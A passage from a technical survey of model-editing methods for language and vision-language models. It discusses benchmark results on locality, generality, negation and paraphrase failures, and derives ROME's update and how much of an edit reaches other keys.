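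*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses a held-out image of the same concept and makes the locality test harder with pictures and questions that resemble the edited ones.

### Medical images

The most detailed results come from M3Bench, which Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026) introduce in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*. It has 16,276 questions about 1,398 medical images. The models generate their answers freely, which avoids the teacher forcing in existing editing libraries. Zhu and colleagues measure generality only on inputs that the unedited model got wrong, so an edit gets no credit for an answer that was already right.

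The table shows their results, in percent, for single edits to LLaVA-Med, a medical model. GRACE and BalancEdit store edits separately and apply one when an input's hidden state is close enough to a stored key. LoRA trains small matrices and adds them to the model's weights. The first five rows give the share of wrong answers that the edit corrected. The last two give the share of other answers that it didn't spoil.

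| Test | MEND | GRACE | BalancEdit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited image and question | 26 | 57 | 100 | 100 |
| Same question, another image with the same finding | 29 | 68 | 82 | 98 |
| Same image, reworded question | 33 | 47 | 71 | 73 |
| Same disease in another kind of scan | 5 | 1 | 5 | 22 |
| Same finding alongside other findings | 17 | 9 | 31 | 63 |
| Same question, unrelated image | 39 | 47 | 59 | 40 |
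| Later scan of the same patient | 53 | 66 | 55 | 42 |

MEND scores 26% here, far below its scores of about 95 on MMEdit. The models, subject matter and scoring all differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to teacher forcing. MEND mostly fails on the edited input itself, so its low scores elsewhere are weak evidence about generality.

LoRA and BalancEdit are more interesting because they install every edit. With LoRA, the correction carries over to 98% of matching images but only 73% of reworded questions. Cheng and colleagues found the reverse on MMEdit, where changing the image did more harm than changing the words. When the same question comes with an unrelated image, the model edited with LoRA gets 60% of the answers it previously had right wrong. Some of the 98% is therefore probably due to the question triggering the new answer whatever the image shows. Many of the benchmark's answers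 are "yes" or "no", so an edit that pushed the model towards "yes" would correct some answers and make others wrong.

The low scores on other kinds of scan are harder to interpret. If one patient's X-ray and another's MRI both show a tumor, the right answer may be the same, but these are facts about two different people, so strictly they don't belong to one knowledge unit. A model that fails on the MRI hasn't learned to recognize the disease from a single correction, which is a lot to expect from one edit. The same objection applies, less strongly, to another patient's image of the same kind. Rewording the question about the original image is the only change in the table that clearly leaves the fact unchanged, and even the two best methods fail on more than a quarter of those inputs.

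An edit that spreads too far can cause errors on a patient's follow-up scans. In one case, with a larger model, Zhu and colleagues used BalancEdit to correct a diagnosis to consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces. The patient's scan three months later was healthy, and the unedited model classified it correctly, but the edited model diagnosed consolidation again.

### When the edited model ignores the picture

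Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing*, tested systematically for this kind of overreach. Suppose an edit teaches a model that the boy in one picture is wearing black shoes. If the edited model is then shown a boy in yellow shoes and asked what color they are, it still answers "black". It gives the same answer when there is no picture. Han and colleagues call this transient blindness.

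De-VQA starts from the edited picture and question, finds a similar pair and some unrelated ones, and recombines the pictures and questions. Its new scores use seven of the 16 possible combinations: two with a mismatched picture and question, two with no picture, and three in which the picture, the question or both are similar to the edited ones. The model passes if it gives any answer other than the edited one.

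In the De-VQA experiments, SERAC scores around 0.99 on most of the standard measures, but on De-VQA itself it scores below 0.3 without a picture, below 0.1 with mismatched pairs and below 0.2 with similar ones. MEND, which looked well balanced on MMEdit, scores only about 0.3 on the similar pairs with MiniGPT-4. MMEdit's image locality measure did not detect these failures because its pictures and questions are both unrelated to the edit.

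The pass rule is crude, though. If the similar question is a paraphrase and comes with the original picture, "black" is correct, but De-VQA marks it as a failure. A model that answers "green" when the shoes are yellow passes. The no-picture tests are also a little odd, since a question about the boy's shoes has no right answer without the picture. The test that pairs the original question with an unrelated picture is cleaner, and the methods also do badly on it.

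Han and colleagues also traced which tokens most influenced the output. After a MEND edit, picture tokens contributed less in the upper layers than before. The researchers then added a locality penalty, which discouraged changes to the model's predictions on three kinds of input that resemble the edited one but shouldn't trigger the edit. Scores rose to about 0.7 on inputs without a picture and on similar pairs, and to about 0.6 on mismatched pairs. An invariance objective for multimodal edits probably needs a similar penalty, because the easiest way for a model to treat all pictures alike is to ignore them.

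### When the new name attaches to the old person

An edited model can pass every test with equivalent pictures and still have learned the wrong thing. Wu and colleagues study edits that change which person a model identifies in a picture. In their running example, they take a picture that the model identifies as Joe Biden and edit the model to answer "Donald Trump" instead. When they then ask for Biden's full name without showing a picture, the edited model often answers "Donald Trump". They call this error entity identity confusion.

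They also ask questions that require the model to recognize the person first, such as which university the person in the picture attended. If the edit has really changed whom the model recognizes, the model should name Trump's university. The table shows their results for LLaVA, in percent.

| Edit | Other pictures of the same person get the new name | Text question about old person gets new name | Picture still leads to old person's facts | Picture leads to new person's facts | Similar people's pictures unaffected |
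|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning, late layers | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| Fine-tuning, early layers | 97.1 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 | 38.7 |
| MEND, late layers | 98.9 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 | 86.8 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 96.4 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 18.8 |

The figures in the first row look strange because the unedited model has not yet learned the new names. It probably gets credit for partial matches, so the changes from that row matter more than the raw figures.

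With MEND, generality is nearly perfect, but the picture leads to the old person's facts as often as before. The edited model calls the man Trump but gives Biden's university. Wu and colleagues conclude that it still recognizes Biden and has learned a shortcut from Biden to Trump's name. Fine-tuning in the late layers may have a simpler explanation. It changes the answers for most pictures of similar people, so the model may have started to say "Donald Trump" whenever someone asks for a name. MEND leaves 86.8% of those answers unchanged, which makes the shortcut more plausible for MEND. A text-only question about a third person's full name would be a better check.

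On LLaVA, confusion gets steadily worse as fine-tuning moves to deeper layers. Wu and colleagues think that early layers identify the person in the picture and later ones retrieve facts about that person, so a late edit can't change the identification. Tuning the encoder or connector causes no extra confusion on text-only questions, but only because those questions never pass through either part. Tuning either part also disturbs most of the answers about similar people.

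### Whether an edited text changes a generated picture

The blue-apple experiment of Gao and colleagues tests the other direction, whether an edit made in text changes the pictures a model draws. They edited three models that both write text and generate images. Text success reached about 92% for some edits that change a relation, such as a person's occupation. The best overall success rate for images was 18.5%, from a model that gave the new answer in text 76.3% of the time. The text measure is lenient because it checks only the first token of the answer, whereas an image counts as a success only if a second model finds the new fact in it.

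A model asked to draw an apple has to recall the apple's edited color without being asked about it, and then draw it. Either step can fail. To separate them, Gao and colleagues had the edited model write out the relevant knowledge before drawing. For the model Ovis-U1, edited with PMET, this raised image success from 9.7% to 28.3%. The written text contained the new fact 53.6% of the time, so the model often stated the fact but failed to draw it. Shapes were particularly hard, and so were facts about who created something, which pictures seldom show.

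Part of the loss occurs before the model draws anything. When the prompt placed the object in a realistic scene instead of asking about it directly, success in text on attributes such as color fell by roughly 70%. When the model wrote out its knowledge first, success fell by only about 10%. So the edit was often still available in text, but the scene prompt alone didn't bring it out.

The connection between the language model and the image generator also seems to matter. In Ovis-U1, a fixed projection compresses the language model's output before it reaches the generator, and Gao and colleagues suggest that it filters out much of the edit's effect. They measured how far the generator's input moved from that of the unedited model, using one minus the cosine similarity. The edit alone moved it by 0.018, compared with 0.154 when the model first wrote out the fact. BLIP3o-4B has no such projection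 and received a stronger signal from the edit alone, but writing out the fact raised its image success only from 18.5% to 19.3%. The three models differ in many other ways, so the projection is only a plausible explanation for Ovis-U1, and it can't be the general one.

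## Tests with negated statements and true-or-false questions

A text edit can also make a model give the new answer where it is wrong. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother language to English, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu and colleagues found that edited models usually did, and they argue that much of the field's reported success is therefore an illusion.

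The tests covered nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, PMET, EMMET and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AlphaEdit restricts each update to directions that should leave existing knowledge unchanged. The facts came from CounterFact, zsRE, Wiki-Counterfact and MQuAKE. For each dataset, 2,000 edits were made in batches of 100.

### Editing and testing with "is" and "is not"

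Liu and colleagues trained the model on two versions of every edit, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and the same sentence with "is not". They tested each version with a prompt ending in "is" and one ending in "is not", and counted how often the output exactly matched the new object. A model that took account of "not" would score high when both the edit and the prompt contain it or neither does, and low otherwise. The table gives the results for MEMIT, in percent.

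| Model and dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| Llama, zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| Llama, MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Llama, Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen, CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 84.9 | 74.4 |
| Qwen, zsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
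| Qwen, MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| Qwen, Wiki-Counterfact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 43.6 | 39.4 |

The other methods did about the same. After an ordinary edit with any of the nine methods, Llama completed an "is not" prompt with the new object in 67% to 77% of CounterFact cases and 83% to 89% of zsRE cases.

Wiki-Counterfact is an exception. With Llama, the figure there is only 4% to 8%, so adding "not" nearly always changed the answer. Liu and colleagues write that every method collapses on all four datasets and that these error scores are usually higher on Wiki-Counterfact, but their tables show far lower scores there after ordinary edits. Evidently, these methods can produce edits that still let a negation change the answer.

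### The case for a shortcut

Liu and colleagues blame the editing objective. An editing method looks for a small change that makes the model produce the new object for one prompt. That change could alter what the model has stored about Darrieux's mother language, or it could link her name to the word "English" regardless of the words in between. The loss on the edit doesn't distinguish between the two because it includes no prompt for which "English" is wrong, and the cruder link may take a smaller change.

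Adversarial attacks on image classifiers use a similar search. An attacker adds faint noise to a picture of a panda until the classifier outputs "gibbon", even though the picture still looks like a panda. These attacks work, so networks must contain ways of reaching an output that have nothing to do with meaning. Editing searches the weights instead of the pixels, and Liu and colleagues see nothing in the procedure that would prevent it from using those ways too.

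*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) had already raised the concern that making "Cowboy Carter" more probable after "Beyoncé's last studio album is" looks like ordinary next-token training. Such training uses fixed text, so it never requires a model to revise what it has learned when the world changes.

Locate-then-edit methods can also be expected to have trouble with "not" because they act at the end of "Darrieux". The prompts with and without "not" have the same key there and retrieve the same value, so only later computation can separate them. But if models also retrieve pretrained facts at the subject's name, as these methods assume, the same problem applies to those facts. Whether editing causes the errors therefore depends on how well unedited models handle negation.

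### How unedited models handle "not"

Liu and colleagues didn't run the unedited models on the negated prompts. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this control in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, although they weren't studying editing. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks. For the questions that each of eight models had originally answered correctly, they counted how often the model repeated its answer under negation, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?".

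Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct did worst, repeating its answer 71% of the time. The best model, Gemma 3-27B, still repeated its answer 37% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' CounterFact test on Llama, MEMIT's "is not" score is also about 71% of its "is" score. The close match is partly luck, since the models and prompts differ and the same ratio is 91% on zsRE and 8% on Wiki-Counterfact. Still, much of the failure after ordinary edits probably comes from a weakness the models already had.

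Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. Inside the network, negation works mainly by weakening retrieval of the original answer and promoting another answer of the same type. It fails when the original has too much support. Editing methods push the new object to a high probability, so edited facts may be especially hard to suppress. A direct test would be to edit facts for which the unedited model drops its old answer after "not", then check whether the edited model drops the new answer too.

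Poor handling of negation in questions can't explain the last column of the table. A model that already answers "French" should not change its answer after an edit stating that Darrieux's mother language is not English. Yet after edits of this kind, the Llama model edited with MEMIT answered the plain CounterFact prompt with the new object 81.5% of the time, whereas Park and colleagues found that the unedited model gives the false object for only 1.3% of prompts. The edits clearly caused this, but MEMIT is built only to make its target word more likely, and here the target was "English". The result shows that the method doesn't treat its training sentence as a claim. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary edit, whose target is the right answer, works by a shortcut.

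### Judging the new fact true or false

In their second test, Liu and colleagues joined each prompt and its new object into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". They told the edited model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply "True" or "False". After MEMIT edits, Llama replied "True" to 64.6% of the CounterFact statements and Qwen to only 37.3%, although both had produced the new object for more than 93% of the plain prompts. On MQuAKE the rates were 32.8% and 14.9%.

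These low scores mean that the edit affects too few inputs, whereas in the negation test it affects too many. A shortcut from "Darrieux" to "English" would explain both faults, because it would still produce "English" when the statement is negated but wouldn't help the model answer "True".

The scoring has some gaps, however. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit but kept those that went from true to false, which lowers the scores. They also included no statements that should be false after the edit, such as one giving Darrieux's mother language as German, so a model that always said "True" would do very well. A bias toward "True" may explain why EMMET on Qwen accepted 74.1% of the statements but produced the new object for 38.2% of MQuAKE prompts. Without a test of pretrained facts in the same format, we also can't tell how much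 of the drop comes from the fact-checking task itself.

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested edited models in a range of contexts by having them assess what they had supposedly learned. They similarly concluded that editing methods often produce the target output without replacing the underlying belief.

### Other questions about the same subject

A better test of the shortcut is to ask something else about the subject. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) does this with EVOKE, a benchmark of 1,489 edits. One edit changes Spike Hughes's place of origin from London to Philadelphia. The edited model should still complete "The profession of Spike Hughes is" with "musician", but if it has merely linked his name to "Philadelphia", it may continue with that instead.

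The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, in percent. The paraphrase column gives the share of prompts for which the new object is more probable than the old one. The next two columns give the share for which the right answer is more probable than the new object. The last column gives the average probability of the new object on other questions about the subject. LTI is the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose.

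| Method | Paraphrase | Other questions, same subject | Same question, other subjects | Probability of new object, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.1 | 97.4 | 82.9 | 0.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.5 | 46.1 | 18.8 | 9.7 |
| ROME | 93.6 | 45.6 | 81.1 | 21.8 |
| ROME with LTI | 89.4 | 57.4 | 81.4 | 14.3 |
| MEMIT | 96.8 | 23.4 | 78.1 | 39.1 |
| MEMIT with LTI | 91.7 | 47.6 | 80.3 | 9.1 |

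ROME and MEMIT hardly change the answers to the same question about other people, but they do a lot of damage to the answers to other questions about the edited person. We would expect this if the name itself had become the trigger. This result is better evidence for the shortcut than the negation test, because the questions have definite answers and the unedited model gets nearly all of them right by the same measure.

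An edited model can also output the new object where it makes no sense. After ROME edited GPT-J to make Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model tended to output "Steve Jobs" for questions like "Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend?" Across such questions, the new object's average probability rose from 0.27% to 41%.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), uses the unedited model as a reference. They put the new fact in its prompt ("Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs") and record its hidden state at the subject and its output probabilities. Then, while searching for the value to store, they give the edited model only the question and penalize differences from the recorded hidden state and probabilities. The aim is for the edited model to use the new fact as it would use information in its prompt, rather than to maximize one word's probability.

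LTI lowers scores on paraphrases by four or five points and considerably improves them on other questions about the subject, though with MEMIT the right answer still ranks ahead less than half the time. When Zhang and colleagues removed the constraint on output probabilities from the ROME version of LTI, the results fell to about the level of ROME alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from a less extreme target.

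Liu and colleagues also included MEMIT with LTI among their nine methods. On Llama and CounterFact, it lowered the rate of wrong answers after "is not" only from 69.4% to 66.9%. LTI weakens the link from name to word, so it should have helped more if that link were the main cause of the negation failures. This result is only suggestive because the two papers used different Llama versions and different numbers of edits, but it agrees with the evidence from unedited models.

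### Methods outside locate-then-edit

Liu and colleagues' negation results cover only locate-then-edit methods, but other editing methods also make models give the new object where it is wrong. In the EVOKE experiments, fine-tuning made models give it for other subjects and for other questions about the edited subject. MEND did the same on GPT-J, even though it got only 54% of paraphrases right. Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes did little damage on Llama-2-7B but got only 21.5% of paraphrases right.

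Methods that store edits separately can retrieve the wrong edit. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) examined GRACE and a similar method, MELO, in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*. These methods can rate the edit prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" as more similar to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". Any similarity threshold loose enough to accept the paraphrase then also accepts the prompt about the wrong city.

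Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that models trained on many varied documents also brought up the new fact in answer to unrelated questions. To prevent this, they marked the documents with a tag and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

### Whether negative examples would help

One possible repair is to train on examples where the new answer is wrong, and Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this with MEMIT. Adding paraphrases of the edit improved the paraphrase score but made every other result worse. Adding other facts about the same subject, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters, improved the results on all four of their tests for overreach. They built these facts to match one of the four, the test on other questions about the subject, so the gain on that test comes partly from practice with its format.

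Rizwan and colleagues trained a small network to place paraphrases near the edit prompt and push irrelevant prompts at least a set distance away. They report that this improved paraphrase success and locality. Prompts outside the training set were harder to separate, because new paraphrases lay farther from the edit than the training ones and new irrelevant prompts lay closer. *ALOE* (2026) uses harder negatives, which are prompts about a different relation of the same subject.

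None of these negatives is a negated version of the edit. Yoon and colleagues did train on negated questions, requiring a larger shift away from the original answer when the model was more confident in it. Their method reduced repeated answers and harmed general ability less than standard fine-tuning, but they didn't apply it to edited facts.

Negated examples can help ROME and MEMIT only indirectly. The affirmative and negated prompts share a key, so training cannot stop the stored value from being retrieved for the negated prompt. Training could only produce a value that later layers combine with "not" more successfully, and those layers do this poorly even for pretrained facts.

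### How an edit can be brittle and excessively invariant at once

The same model can fail on paraphrases, which keep the meaning, and ignore "not", which changes it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains how both kinds of fault can occur in one image classifier. A common way to make a classifier robust is to choose a distance $\varepsilon$ and train the classifier to give the same answer for every image within $\varepsilon$ of a training image. This works only if images with the same meaning are always closer together than images with different meanings.

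Pixel distance doesn't have this property. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, but moving the 3 slightly to one side can change many more. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the classifier may still misread the shifted 3. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough to cover the shifted 3, it also covers the 5, and training teaches the classifier to call the 5 a 3.

The researchers tested a classifier mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate when every pixel could change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The guarantee assumes that such changes never alter which digit the image shows. On 50 digits that the researchers altered by hand within that limit, the classifier agreed with human labelers only 12% of the time. On automatically altered images that people read as a new digit, more robust classifiers agreed with people 8% to 27%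 of the time, compared with 51% for an ordinary classifier. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits helped, but models trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

The experiments used handwritten digits, but the argument about distance applies to any measure of similarity. In a locate-then-edit method, the relevant distance is between keys. It is zero between "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and the same prompt with "not" added. It isn't zero for the CounterFact paraphrase that opens with a sentence about Shayna and Yossel, because the text before the name has changed. The negated prompt is therefore closer to the edit than the paraphrase is, even though only the paraphrase should get the same answer. An edit can easily miss the paraphrase and still affect the negated prompt, and extending the edit to more paraphrases won't exclude the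 negated prompt.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance without this defect is as hard as solving the classification task. For editing, this means that even with a better similarity measure, someone must still decide which prompts share an answer.

An invariance objective trained only on prompts that should agree risks the same error as a large $\varepsilon$. It also needs prompts that resemble the edit but should not get the new answer, and the usual preservation loss covers only some of them. Keeping the old answer is right for a question about Darrieux's birthplace. For the negated prompt it can be wrong, because "English" was a true continuation of "is not" before the edit and is a false one afterwards. There the objective has to penalize the new object itself, for example with

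$$-\log\big(1 - p_{\theta'}(y^* \mid x^-)\big),$$

where $x^-$ is a prompt for which the new object $y^*$ is wrong. A true-or-false statement needs a target of its own, since "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is French" has to change from true to false.

The negative prompts also need variety. If every one of them contains "not", the model can keep the penalty low by avoiding "English" whenever the prompt contains it. It would then fail on "It is not in dispute that the mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", where "English" is the right answer.

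## What the arithmetic of a weight edit predicts for a reworded question

For methods that rewrite a weight matrix, the similarity between keys determines how much of an edit reaches each prompt. ROME changes one matrix by a known formula, so we can calculate what the edited matrix returns for any other key. With some further assumptions, we can also predict which reworded questions should get the new answer.

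### How much of the edit reaches another key

Let $W$ be the matrix before the edit, $k_*$ the key at the end of "Darrieux" and $v_*$ the value that makes the model continue with "English". Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that already holds many other pairs, with their keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$. They assume that training has made the total squared error $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$ as small as possible, which requires

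$$WKK^\top = VK^\top.$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should keep this error as small as it can while returning exactly the new value for the edited key, so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The usual method for finding a minimum under a constraint introduces an unknown vector $\Lambda$ and gives

$$\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. The constraint then fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is ROME's update:

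$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the keys at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

To see what a different prompt retrieves, we multiply the edited matrix by that prompt's key $k$:

$$\hat W k - Wk = s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

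The edit makes the same change for every key, scaled by a single number, $s(k)$, which is the share of the edit that reaches key $k$. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived this number in *Knowledge in Superposition* to explain why repeated edits damage a model. Its numerator is the whitened similarity between $k$ and the edited key, and its denominator is the whitened similarity of the edited key with itself, so the edited key has a share of 1. For a single edit, MEMIT's tolerance for a small error adds a constant to the denominator, which lowers every share by the same factor.

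Whitening can separate keys that point in nearly the same direction. Suppose keys had two components, the first about 10 for nearly every token and the second usually about 1 in size. The edited key is (10, 2), another name for the same person has the key (10, 1), and an unrelated person has (10, −0.5). The cosine similarities of the last two to the edited key are 0.995 and 0.97. Whitening divides each component by its typical size, which turns the three keys into (1, 2), (1, 1) and (1, −0.5). The dot product of the edited key with itself is now 1 + 4 = 5. With the other name's key it is 1 + 2 = 3, and with the unrelated person's key it is 1 − 1 = 0. The other name therefore receives 3/5 = 0.6 of the edit, and the unrelated person receives none.

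The key depends only on the name and the text before it, so new words after the name, including "not", leave the share at 1. In Hu and colleagues' data, "University of Washington is based in" and "University of Washington is located in" have a share of 1.00. Text before the name or a different name for the same subject can lower the share. Locate-then-edit methods still take the key from the last token of the subject (*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, 2026), so these predictions apply to current methods too.

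ROME's original code departs from the formula by using two different keys in the update, one averaged over random prefixes and one from the bare prompt, as *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) explains. If these keys have little whitened similarity, the code divides by a number close to zero and the update becomes enormous. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that the keys differ sharply in the cases where a ROME edit ruins GPT-J. In those cases, the bare prompt's key comes from the first token of the input. Llama-2 normally puts a start marker before every prompt, which protected it, but it also collapsed when the researchers removed the marker. A corrected version, R-ROME, uses the same key throughout the update.

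### When the new answer wins

To predict an answer from a share, we need the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. A lead of 3 logits makes one token about 20 times as probable as another. Suppose "French" leads "English" by 3 logits before the edit, and the edit puts "English" ahead by 5 on the edit prompt, a shift of 8 logits.

If everything after the edited layer responded linearly, the edit would shift the logit gap by $8s$ toward "English" for a prompt with share $s$. "English" would win when $8s > 3$, which requires a share above 0.375. At a share of 0.4, "English" leads by 0.2 logits and the edit succeeds, but at 0.3 "French" still leads by 0.6 and the edit fails. A small change in the key can therefore turn a success into a failure, even though the share hardly changes. For "English" to be nine times as probable as "French", it would need a lead of about 2.2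 logits and therefore a share of 0.65.

A stronger edit lowers the threshold. If "English" leads by 9 logits on the edit prompt, the total movement is 12 and the threshold falls to 3/12, so the prompt with a share of 0.3 now gets the new answer. But the stronger edit also shifts the logits more for other people. For another French actor, whose key has a share of 0.2, "French" leads "English" by 2 logits before any edit. The first edit reduces that lead by 1.6, which leaves the answer correct, but the stronger edit reduces it by 2.4 and makes the answer wrong.

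Suppose an edit moves the balance by $M$ on its own prompt and by $Ms$ on another prompt, where $s$ is that prompt's share of the shift. For the edit to work, $Ms$ must exceed the old answer's lead on every equivalent prompt and stay below the current answer's lead on every unrelated prompt. If all these leads were equal, some value of $M$ could meet both conditions only if every equivalent prompt had a larger share than every unrelated one. When the keys give an unrelated prompt a larger share than an equivalent one, changing the strength of the edit can only exchange one kind of error for the other.

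### Bounds on similarity

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, turned similar reasoning into two bounds. Let $\beta(k) = k^\top C^{-1}k_*$ be the whitened similarity before any division. Each token has an output vector $w$, whose product with the final hidden state gives that token's logit. The matrix $W_V$ belongs to an attention layer that carries information from the name to the end of the prompt. The old object leads by $\epsilon_1$ before the edit, the new one should lead by $\epsilon_2$ afterwards, and on an unrelated prompt the right answer leads the new object by $\epsilon_3$. Every equivalent prompt must then satisfy

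$$\beta(k) \ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2}{\lVert (w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})^\top W_V\rVert\,\lVert v_*\rVert},$$

and every unrelated prompt must satisfy

$$|\beta(k)| \ \le\ \frac{\epsilon_3}{\max_w \lVert w - w_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert W_V\rVert\,\lVert v_*\rVert}.$$

The length of the new value, $\lVert v_*\rVert$, is in both denominators. A longer value makes the first bound easier to satisfy and the second harder, which is the same conflict as in the example.

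Both bounds use the largest effect that vectors of those lengths could have, which may exceed the edit's real effect. A reworded prompt below the first bound must therefore fail, but one above it may fail too, because the value might point in an unhelpful direction. An unrelated prompt within the second bound will keep its answer, and one above it may still do so.

The derivation also treats the retrieved change as $\beta(k)\,v_*$. ROME's actual update divides the similarity by the edited key's similarity with itself and uses the difference $v_* - Wk_*$ in place of $v_*$. The derivation also requires every paraphrase to reach the lead $\epsilon_2$. If $\epsilon_2$ is the 5 logits of the example, a paraphrase needs a share of 1 to reach it, whereas changing the answer takes a share of only 0.375.

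The biggest simplification is Yan and colleagues' assumption that the edited layer affects the output through a single attention layer. In their experiments, the edit is at layer 5 of Llama-2-7B, and more than 25 layers follow, each with its own attention and MLP. They argue that the direct path matters most, which may be true. However, they don't use the bounds to calculate a threshold for any real edit. The bounds are useful for identifying which quantities matter, but not for predicting success rates.

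### Keys of reworded names

Yan and colleagues measured how much the keys for CounterFact subjects change when the input changes. They used GPT-4o mini to generate ten other names for each subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for Slovenia. They also shuffled the tokens of the name and, separately, put 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text before the prompt. For reworded and shuffled names, similarity to the original key usually fell below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of random keys. With the Wikipedia text in front, similarity ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9.

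These figures are divided by the subject's similarity with itself, so they should correspond to the shares above. However, it is unclear whether the plot compares rewordings with the original key, as its description states, or with each other, as the appendix describes. Comparing rewordings with each other would not give the share of an edit.

ROME's success rates are broadly in line with the measurements. It gave the new answer on 61% to 63% of reworded names, about 13% of shuffled names and 90% of prompts with long text in front. However, if most reworded names have shares below 0.4 and the threshold is near 3/8, fewer should succeed. ROME's edits may be strong enough to make the threshold much lower, and Yan and colleagues found that edited values are considerably longer than the originals. But Meng and colleagues stop the search for a value once the loss falls to 0.05, when the new object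 has a probability of about 95%, which limits how far an edit overshoots. The later layers also probably don't respond linearly.

A more direct test would be to calculate the share for each prompt and check whether it predicts which prompts fail. Yan and colleagues report similarities and success rates separately. They also give no results for the unedited model on the reworded names, so we don't know how often it would have recalled the old fact when given those names. GPT-4o mini had to supply ten names for every subject, and a little-known actor may not have ten.

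The key also can't explain all failures on paraphrases. In these experiments, ROME succeeded on 63.8% of CounterFact's paraphrases, compared with 89.8% when unrelated text came before the unchanged prompt. CounterFact's paraphrases keep the subject's name, so their keys differ from the original only because of the text before the name. If adding 512 tokens of text lowers success by about 10 points, most of the further 26-point drop probably comes from the new wording after the name. That wording can only affect how later layers use the retrieved value.

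R-ROME scored 58.9% to 61.7% on reworded names, about the same as ROME, so the mistake in ROME's code isn't responsible for these failures.

### Unrelated names with similar keys

Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys similar to those of CounterFact subjects. One of the closest matches to "Michael Jordan" was at the word "Kobe" in a passage about basketball, with a whitened similarity of 3,898.8. One of the closest to "BMW Z3" was at a mention of the Toyota Celica. Many similarities were above 2,500, which they call extremely high, and they conclude that edits to these subjects would inevitably affect the unrelated text.

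These scores, unlike those for reworded names, are not divided by the subject's similarity with itself, so we can't read them as shares, and their size depends on how $C$ is scaled. If $C$ is an average over a sample of tokens, the average similarity of a token in that sample with itself is exactly the number of components in a key, which is 11,008 for Llama-2-7B. On that scale, the match between Michael Jordan and Kobe would be a share of about 0.35, and a score of 2,500 would be about 0.23. These estimates are rough because individual names can be far from the average, but shares of that size wouldn't make a changed answer inevitable. The search also kept only the ten closest matches for each subject, so it shows that collisions exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

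Hu and colleagues compared the keys of 128 facts from CounterFact in 11 models, using properly normalised shares. Most shares were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some large ones, and larger models in the same family tended to have fewer. In the first layer of GPT2-Small, an edit to the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky would reach the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky with a share of 0.98. The share in the other direction is different, at 0.87, because the denominator comes from the edited key.

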